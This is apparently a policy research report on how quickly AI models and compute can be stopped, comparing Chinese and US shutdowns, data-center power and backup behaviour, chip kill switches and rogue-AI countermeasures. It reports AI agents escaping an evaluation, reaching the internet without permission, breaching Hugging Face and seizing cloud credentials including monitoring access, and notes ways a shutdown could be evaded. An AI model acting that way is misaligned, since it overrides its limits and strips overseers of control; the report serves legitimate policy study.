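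Most of the affected "agents" were characters that users had designed for conversation, role-playing or language practice. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes them from the agents that shop, make bookings or automate office work, which the platforms kept. Shutting down the second group would be much more relevant to a dangerous model, because those agents can act on other systems.

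Doubao called its decision a product adjustment, and the companies didn't say they were obeying the state. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who suggested that the companies wanted to reduce legal risk and spend less on features that made little money. If the second motive played a part, the closures are a poor guide to how companies would respond to an order that threatened an important product.

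The closures were also partial. The underlying models kept running, and Doubao let users view and export their old conversations until October 15. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), so ByteDance was moving at least some of the activity to a product where it could apply the new rules. The dates of July 10 and 15 come from the companies' own announcements, and nobody published a timed test of when the features went off.

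### No public order against a frontier model

There is no public record of Chinese authorities ordering a developer to withdraw a frontier model or stop a training run. The largest recent enforcement campaign mostly targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material, and content that harmed children. By September 2, 2026, officials had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and taken action against 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot tightened their checks on training material and answers but stayed online.

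The lack of a publicly known order is only weak evidence that none exists. A developer that cancelled a training run after a private summons would have no reason to announce it, and regulators who can refuse to register a model may seldom need to order one withdrawn. An order to shut down a popular chatbot would be much harder to hide, because millions of users would notice.

### The Chinese and US orders side by side

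The table also includes Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the only one of these cases in which a government order took a frontier model offline.

| Case | Notice given | Time to stop | Completeness | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines in Xinjiang, June 2021 | At most a few weeks after the State Council statement | Deadline of June 9; actual time unknown | Mines with 1.9 gigawatts reportedly offline | None |
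| Bitcoin mines in Sichuan, June 2021 | Two days for 26 named companies | About two days | Known mines closed; hidden mining continued in China | None |
| Homework search apps, December 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | Removal from app stores | Apps could return after approval |
| Exam limits on chatbots, 2025 and 2026 | Months, since the exam dates are public; no published order | On schedule; one feature was off before the first paper | Answers to exam questions only | Same day, after each paper |
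| Humanlike AI rules, July 2026 | 96 days from the final rules | Scheduled for July 10 and 15 | Custom characters only; models kept running | None announced |
| Two Claude models in the US, June 2026 | None in the letter; a phone call about four hours earlier | 4 hours 38 minutes | Public access ended; weights and other models remained | Fable 5 returned after about 18 days |

The Chinese shutdowns were either scheduled in advance or not very urgent, so the time column doesn't show that the United States could act faster. The exam and companion cases followed a calendar. Doubao removed its custom characters 12 days after announcing the change because it had chosen that date, and ByteDance's engineers could presumably have done it in an afternoon. Officials in Sichuan were in more of a hurry, but they were worried about energy use and financial risk, and leaving a mine open for a few more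 days would not have done serious harm.

The orders also required quite different work. Anthropic controlled one service centrally and could withdraw it with software. In Sichuan, power companies had to disconnect mines in 15 counties, and the mines' owners were losing their business. Doing that in two days is arguably more impressive than Anthropic's four and a half hours. But nobody depended on the mines. A power cut at one of Alibaba's data centers could interrupt payments, online shops and government services, so officials would probably hesitate much longer before ordering it.

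Uneven publicity also distorts the comparison. Outsiders could time the Claude withdrawal to the minute, but they learned of the Sichuan order only from a leaked notice. If Chinese officials have ever stopped a model with a phone call, that might be the fastest case, but it would not appear in the table. An order that a company ignored or delayed for weeks would also be missing.

The closest match between the two countries may be China's exam-period limits and the US government's request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners. In both cases, companies held back part of a product without a public legal order because they expected to need the government's goodwill later. Informal pressure on a large developer seems to work in either country, at least when the company loses only a few hours or weeks of business.

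The mining ban has no such counterpart in the United States. Chinese officials ordered grid companies to cut power to private computing across whole provinces, against the owners' wishes, and the companies complied. American utilities have never had to cut off data centers over what the computers were doing, so there is no record of how long they would take or whether they would insist on a court order first.

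## Engineering evidence: how fast computing can be stopped

Once someone with access decides to act, software can cut off a customer or slow a whole cluster in about a minute, and a utility can disconnect a building from the grid in seconds. But a disconnected data center usually keeps computing on its own batteries and generators, as dozens did in Virginia in July 2024.

| Method | Time once someone acts | Who has to act | What can keep going | Main damage | How to confirm the stop |
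|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block users' access | About a minute for one customer | The developer, and any reseller with its own controls | The chips and the developer's internal use | Customers lose the service | Send a test request |
| End a job | Probably about a minute | The developer, or a cloud company that runs the scheduler | Automatic restarts, unless engineers turn them off | Work since the last checkpoint | Read the chips' power use |
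| Disable the network | Probably minutes; no published test | The data-center operator or cloud company | Work that doesn't need the cut connection | Other customers on that network lose service | Check the machines on site |
| Cut the power | Seconds to leave the grid, but much longer to stop the chips | The utility, then someone on site | Everything with backup power | All work in the building stops; the grid may become unstable | Read the meters on the racks |
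| Disable chips remotely | No known working system | The chip maker | Chips without the feature | Any business that uses the chips could lose them | Unclear |

### Blocking users and ending jobs

Anthropic took four and a half hours to withdraw Claude Fable 5, but very little of that was machine time. In the customer log, the first refusal came 61 seconds after the last answer.

To end a training run, an engineer sends a command to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. No developer has published a timed test of stopping a frontier training run. The closest measurements come from the electricity industry, which wants AI data centers to use less power when the grid is under strain.

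*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes a five-day trial in London in December 2025 on a cluster of 96 Nvidia chips. The cluster drew about 130 kilowatts while it trained a changing mix of models. National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, and the research institute EPRI sent it 22 requests to cut power, some without warning. Software from the start-up Emerald AI carried out the requests by pausing jobs and capping the power of individual chips. In one surprise test the cluster cut its power by 30 percent within 40 seconds, and in another by 40 percent in about a minute.

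An earlier trial in Phoenix was larger but slower. Coskun (2025) reports that a cluster of 256 chips used 25 percent less power for three hours. The cluster reduced its power use gradually over 15 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. The slow pace was probably deliberate, because the local utility needed help with a predictable evening peak.

The London trial is encouraging for a government because outsiders sent the commands and no engineer at the data center had to approve each one. But Nebius had agreed to take part and could have disconnected the software at any time. Emerald AI also designed its software to protect important work, and the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance during long power reductions. A developer would probably give a frontier training run the highest priority. Officials worried about that run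 would therefore need to name it, because a general request to use less power might slow everything else.

The London trial also used only 96 chips, so its results may not apply to a cluster of 100,000. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* calls the trial the blueprint for Aurora, a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia. Tests at Aurora would show whether the response stays as fast on a cluster several hundred times larger.

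The London team checked its results by reading each chip's power use every few seconds and comparing the readings with those from separate meters on the racks. The same method would help confirm a shutdown, because a chip drawing almost no power can't be training anything. Officials would have to keep watching, though, in case the run restarted automatically.

### What a checkpoint saves

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. If someone stops the run without warning, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which is 15 minutes' worth on average. The expected loss is 100,000 chips × 0.25 hours, or 25,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $50,000.

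| Event | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt stop, average case | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Abrupt stop just before the next checkpoint | 50,000 | $100,000 |
| One hour spent restarting | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| One idle day | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 18.5 idle days, as long as Fable 5 was offline | 44.4 million | $88.8 million |

Stopping a run therefore costs little, and nearly all the cost comes from keeping the chips idle afterwards. After 15 minutes, the idle time has cost as much as the lost work. Officials who were unsure about a warning could halt the run for an hour to investigate, at an average cost of about $250,000, which is very little for a company that may be spending billions on computing. A developer might ask for time to save a checkpoint first, but the work lost would be worth so little that officials would have no strong financial reason to wait.

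Checkpoints also make a halt easy to undo. If the warning turns out to be false, the developer can resume with almost nothing lost. A developer that wants to evade the order can also resume from a checkpoint on another cluster.

These figures don't account for the delay, which may matter more than the chips if a competitor releases its model first. They also don't account for other work the developer may have for the idle chips, which would reduce the loss. The example doesn't cover inference either, and a checkpoint doesn't help a hospital or bank whose software stops working when a model goes offline.

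### Disconnecting the network

External links connect a cluster to the internet and the developer's offices, while much faster internal links connect its chips to each other. If an operator cuts the external links, users lose access and nobody can send the weights out that way, but a training run with all its data on site can continue. Cutting the internal links halts the run, because each chip needs results from the others to continue. It may not stop inference, because some models can run on a single server.

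An engineer can turn off a network switch with a short command, so a cooperative operator could probably disconnect a cluster within minutes. But engineers monitor the machines over the same network, so if they cut it before the job ends, someone may have to go to the building to find out whether the chips are still working. It would usually be better to end the job first, then disconnect the cluster to stop anyone from restarting the job.

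Accidental outages give some idea of the damage a shutdown could cause. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's system for managing internet addresses disrupted its cloud region in northern Virginia, causing problems for Snapchat, Roblox, the messaging app Signal and several British banks. Amazon fixed the original fault in less than three hours, but customers had trouble starting new servers for about 11 hours after that. On November 18, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and X unreachable for many users for several hours.

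The Amazon and Cloudflare outages were accidental, and a planned shutdown could be much narrower. But Amazon's outage suggests that officials should expect a restart to take longer than the stop when many services depend on one another. During the Cloudflare outage, many people couldn't reach ChatGPT even though nothing was wrong with OpenAI's chips, so an unreachable website is poor evidence that the computing behind it has stopped.

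### Why a power cut may not stop the chips

At about 7 pm on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a power line in northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Within 82 seconds, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of data centers involved at 60.

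The utility hadn't disconnected any of them. NERC's *Incident Review*, by the organization that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power. The sequence went like this:

1. The failure caused a short circuit, and the utility's equipment isolated the line within a fraction of a second.
2. The equipment at both ends of the line automatically tried to reconnect it. Each attempt caused another short circuit, making six in all.
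3. Each one pulled the local voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, for at most 66 milliseconds.
4. Many data centers counted these dips. Their controls typically moved them to backup power after three dips within a minute, and left them there until someone reconnected them by hand.

At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid at once and stayed off for hours. But the backup power was there to keep the computers running, and the review doesn't report that any of them stopped.

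When grid power fails, a data center's backup batteries take over instantly and carry the load until diesel generators start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. A data center with this backup would handle a government-ordered power cut much like the 2024 line failure, and the training run would continue without interruption.

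To complete the shutdown, someone would have to turn off the generators and batteries on site, or stop fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. The operator's staff could turn off the equipment quickly. If they refused, officials would need people who could enter the building and knew the equipment.

Backup power is one reason to be careful about using the shutdown of Sichuan's Bitcoin mines as a precedent. A mine usually has little backup power because the owner loses only the income from the hours it is offline. Cutting grid power to a data center with full backup might not stop any computing on the first day.

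Training clusters may lack full backup power. If an abrupt stop costs an average of $50,000 in lost work, a developer may decide that generators for the whole cluster aren't worth buying. A power cut might then end a training run immediately, while halls in the next building kept serving customers. Officials would need to know how each hall gets its backup power, which companies seldom disclose.

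### How a sudden disconnection endangers the grid

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large user suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much and speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal 60 cycles per second. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or trigger safety systems that disconnect other machines. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC comparing the sudden loss of a large user to a large nuclear power plant coming online without warning.

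In 2024 the frequency reached only 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that normally supports it. Nobody lost power as a result. NERC was concerned mainly because planners had prepared for power stations failing suddenly, but not for so many customers disconnecting at once.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when an overheated cable pulled loose from its fitting on another line in northern Virginia, apparently because of incorrectly tightened bolts. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from the grid operator PJM and the local utility, Dominion. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts left the grid in response. PJM estimated the total transfer at about 3,800 megawatts,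 the largest it had ever experienced.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time to rebalance | About 4 minutes for frequency to settle | 9 minutes to return within PJM's limits |
| Return to the grid | Hours for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

The second wave in 2026 is worrying because one group of data centers set off another. A government that cut off many sites at once could start a similar chain reaction and disconnect sites it had meant to leave alone. Dominion's two main groups of data centers in northern Virginia have peak demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. Cutting off both could remove up to 6,400 megawatts of demand, about 1.7 times as much as in July 2026.

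Officials could avoid most of this danger by warning the grid operator and disconnecting sites in stages. PJM needed nine minutes to rebalance after losing 3,800 megawatts without notice, so a planned sequence might take about an hour, though no one has tested one. Disconnecting a single site would be less dangerous, since even the computing equipment at SpaceX's Colossus 2 draws less power than the grid lost in 2024.

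Ending a job only partly avoids the problem. If every chip at a site that size went idle together, demand could fall by hundreds of megawatts in seconds, even with the building still connected. The London software could help by lowering power at a set rate.

Reconnection needs the same care, because a large load that returns suddenly has much the same effect as a power station failing. In August 2019, Britain lost 1,380 megawatts of generation within seconds. Grid frequency fell from around 50 hertz to 48.8, and automatic protection cut off about 1.1 million customers. The grid in the eastern United States is far bigger and could absorb a larger shock, but NERC still recommends that utilities and large customers agree on how fast the customers may reconnect.

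Federal regulators ordered NERC in July 2026 to submit the first enforceable standards for data centers and similar users by the end of the year. The first phase won't cover how large a voltage dip these users must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. Wharton expects rules on that in 2027. NERC's draft rules would require owners and operators of computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines to register. Grid planners want the list for their own work, but officials could also use it to find out whom to call about a large site.

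### Finding chips and switching them off remotely

A remote switch inside the chip would work even if a data center had backup power. It could also reach a cluster whose owner refused to cooperate, and perhaps one that officials couldn't find. Nvidia says its products have no such switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that hackers who learned to trigger one could disable machines around the world. The company points out that its chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It compares the idea with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government plan for encryption with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

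Nvidia was also responding to an accusation from the CAC, which had summoned it to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the alleged backdoor could work as a remote kill switch.

The security argument is strong against a secret switch or one with a single master key, but weaker against an openly documented switch that needs approval from several parties. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since few Chinese companies would want chips that Washington could turn off. The CAC's suspicion makes sense too, because a switch controlled from the United States would let a foreign government stop Chinese companies' chips during a crisis unrelated to AI safety.

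A remote switch would have technical limits too, because a chip can't receive a command if its owner has disconnected it from the internet. Engineers could instead design chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a new permit, but then the time to stop would depend on how long each permit lasted. With weekly permits, a chip could run for up to seven more days after the order. An outage at the office issuing the permits could also stop chips that were meant to keep running.

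Location checks have made more progress. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through fiber-optic cable. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer, provided it can prove its identity so that another machine can't answer for it. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, though usually not to one building.

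*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses this delay along with data from the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, about as many as in one large training cluster. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

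The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to Legis1, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to put the main requirements in place. The semiconductor industry's trade group objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't confirm this.

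By December 9 the House had included the bill in its final version of the annual defense bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill.

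The act wouldn't help much with a domestic shutdown. It applies to exports, so it wouldn't show officials where an American developer's chips were, and checking a chip's location doesn't turn it off. It might help if a developer had moved a checkpoint to a cluster abroad. Chinese regulators, who already suspect that the chips contain hidden switches, may see required location checks as a step toward such switches and push buyers toward Huawei's chips.

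Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of such tools in July 2025. "High" means that no technological hurdles remain, "medium" that real-world use still needs significant effort, and "low" that there is no functional prototype. The last column is an estimate based on what has happened since.

| Tool | 2025 rating | Developments by December 2026 | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | High | NERC's draft rules would create a register of large sites | High |
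| Controls at the data center, such as switching off chips or limiting connections | High | Two large grid events showed how well backup power works | High with access to the site |
| Monitoring or limiting work through software | Low | Trials cut power by up to 40 percent on command | Medium if the operator cooperates, otherwise low |
| Location checks built into chips | Low | Demonstrations on H100s; Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips | Medium |
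| Limits on use built into chips | Low | Nvidia says it has no remote switches and opposes them | Low |

Location checks have improved the most, but the tools in use still depend partly on software that the customer installs. A smuggler might remove that software or never connect the chips to the internet. Officials would then know that some chips were not responding, but not where those chips were.

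## Scenario studies and policy arguments: copies out of reach and the decision to act

A government can make a developer stop publishing a model's weights, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. China is more exposed to this problem than the United States because most of its leading models are open-weight. The strongest American models are closed, so their developers can withdraw them worldwide, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

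### Copies and servers abroad

Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of the world's open-model downloads over the past year, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face that 凤凰网 cites. American models made up 15.8 percent, so the United States has some exposure too. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them.

If Chinese officials discovered that one version of Qwen was dangerous, Alibaba could delete the files from its own sites and ask Hugging Face to remove them too. Existing copies would keep working, and so would the models that other developers had built from them. There are probably far fewer usable copies than downloads, since people often download the same files twice or delete them later. But even if only one Qwen download in a thousand survived, 600,000 copies would remain.

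Model copies that nobody can withdraw are sometimes useful in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first tried to analyze the attack with closed models. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, where neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have switched it off.

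Barnett and colleagues judge that limits on open release are technically ready, so the obstacles are political. They also list the option of building models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen or leaked weights much less useful, but no working prototype exists. A government that wants to keep a model within reach therefore has to act before the developer publishes it.

Beijing has less control over computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing Chinese companies use is outside China. Beijing could order a developer to end its jobs there, and a cooperative developer could do so remotely. But if the developer refused or had lost control, Chinese officials could not send police into the data center or tell the local utility to cut the power.

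The US government faces the same limits at American-owned sites overseas. A company's management can stop a service abroad, as Amazon did when it revoked access to Fable 5 in all its regions. But if the managers resisted, American officials would need help from the host government, which might hesitate if local hospitals or banks relied on the site.

| Where the model runs | What Beijing could do | What Washington could do |
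|---|---|---|
| A data center in China | Order the developer or owner to stop; cut the power | Ask Beijing |
| Servers a Chinese company rents abroad | Order the company to end its jobs | Order the owner to end the contract if it is American; otherwise ask the host country |
| A data center in the United States | Ask Washington | Order the developer or owner to stop, if a law allows it |
| An American-owned site abroad | Ask Washington or the host country | Order the parent company to stop; ask the host country to cut the power |
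| Downloaded copies on private machines | Limit further publication; search for copies at home | The same, with weaker powers to restrict publication |

### Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread

An AI is much easier to shut down while it is still confined to data centers, but officials would have to find it first. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its internet address and using tools that recognize AI-written text. Officials could also slow its spread by requiring identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, where an AI might rent servers or hire people. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down every copy could still be effectively impossible.

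*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do on its own if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. It covers nuclear electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and the use of other AI programs against the rogue one.

**Electromagnetic pulses.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter wire, which could destroy small electronic parts. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of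 the world's land.

Even then, the chips might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulse could damage the power grid more than the computers, leaving people without electricity while the AI ran on backup power. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer notes that if officials knew which data centers the AI was using, they would do better to cut the power there.

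**Shutting down the internet.** The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of them would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States. The government could instead try to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Beijing would have much less influence over them than Washington would.

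Without the root servers, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day because other machines store copies of the addresses. A capable AI could also use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would carry some of it.

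An internet shutdown would also disrupt payments, traffic control and public safety services. Even if it worked, it would only stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and delete those copies, and organize the search without the internet.

**AI against AI.** Engineers could release programs that spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power, or that find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks such tools might be more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though they are highly speculative. The defenders could give their programs whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power one machine at a time. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

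Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable. The paper is a preliminary analysis without experiments and covers only what one country could do at short notice. If governments agreed on plans beforehand, they could carry out many local shutdowns at once, which would do much less damage.

### How long the Hugging Face breach went undetected

OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face in only four and a half days, but OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the company's technical report, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives the public dates.

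| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the June 27 alert |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | About 30 days before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation | 0 |
| July 9 | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 12 |
| July 13 | The attack ends | 16 |
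| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible | 19 |
| July 18–19 | OpenAI employees begin to see signs that their agents had escaped | 21–22 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 24 |

The last recorded action came after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Most of the roughly 17,600 actions took place within one day, so a government that needed two days to approve an order could have acted too late to stop most of the attack.

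Perez says OpenAI took four days to trace the attack, while the dates in Forlini's article suggest that five or six days passed between the end of the attack and the first signs inside OpenAI. By either account, OpenAI took longer to recognize its own agents than Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide.

The danger continued after Hugging Face shut the agents out. On July 19, three days after the public disclosure, agents gained control of a machine in OpenAI's testing environment and then obtained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Sabin doesn't report that they disabled the tool, but officials confirming a shutdown might not be able to rely on the developer's own monitoring.

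State reporting rules didn't help, because California officials said the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold of the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

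Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16, but there is no public evidence that any government knew the source of the attack before OpenAI did. An official with full power to stop OpenAI's evaluation would therefore have had no reason to use that power until at least the weekend of July 18. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on June 27, but they judged that they didn't need to.

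OpenAI eventually deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype that had driven most of the attack, and cut off researchers' access to it. The company did this without a shutdown order and hasn't said how long it took.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic later found that Claude had broken into other organizations' systems three times in more than 141,000 evaluations. At that rate, a regulator could watch tens of thousands of tests without seeing a reason to order a shutdown.

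### A simulated White House meeting

RAND has tested how American officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. The participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

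In the first round, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but to work with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They saw these responses as incompatible, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first few days could ruin the chance of cooperation that a shutdown might need.

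Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. But the players thought the government had little ability to shut down particular systems. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to reach all the companies that had built them, some of which were foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into equipment in advance. In two of the runs, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

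The exercise helps show what officials would want to know, but it doesn't measure how fast they would act. The designers chose the one-week gap between rounds, and nobody had to stop a real computer. The players were advising an American president, so the exercise can't show whether Chinese officials would decide faster.

### Reasons to put off an order

Even with good evidence, officials may worry about disrupting the economy and public services, especially if a model has been in use for much longer than Fable 5's three days. A hospital might not know that a supplier relied on the model until the model went offline. The RAND players wanted estimates of the wider effects of emergency measures but didn't have them.

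Officials also have to consider how a shutdown would affect the AI industry. Rozenshtein observed during the June suspension that a long ban could shake confidence in American AI as a whole. Chinese leaders are planning a 2 trillion yuan computing program, so they have similar reasons not to frighten investors.

Officials may also fear that the rival country will keep developing AI. This matters less if the danger comes from one model, because other domestic developers can keep working, but much more if officials want to halt all frontier training. Stopping alone would let the other country catch up or move ahead and would leave much of the danger in place. A joint halt would avoid both problems, but each government would need a way to know that the other had stopped.

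### The US-China incident channel

At talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

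The White House announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while the Chinese announcement refers to AI incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. Still, an American official who didn't want to report an embarrassing incident could argue that the model involved wasn't superintelligent.

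In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next talks were due in November, but it is unclear whether they took place.

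The channel might not have worked quickly in July if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. Washington couldn't have warned Beijing about agents that OpenAI hadn't recognized. But Beijing could have asked whether an American laboratory was responsible, which might have led OpenAI to check its systems sooner. That would also have helped with the question that divided the RAND players, whether they faced a rival state or a runaway machine.

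The public announcements do not commit either side to stop a model after receiving a warning. Each government might also suspect that a warning was a trick to make it pause, and would want evidence. Sharing that evidence could reveal how a secret model works, so it would help for officials to agree in advance on a minimum amount of information to share.

### The Pentagon dispute and the risk of abuse

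Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a government shutdown power days before the June suspension. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he said the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

Critics of such a power can point to the government's treatment of Anthropic. The company had asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). When the export-control letter arrived in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof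 that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

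That reasoning complicates shutdown policy. A developer that keeps control of its model can withdraw it in an emergency, but a military that depends on the model may see that control as a threat, because the developer could switch the model off during a war. The government may therefore want some models to have a reliable off switch and others to have none that the developer can use.

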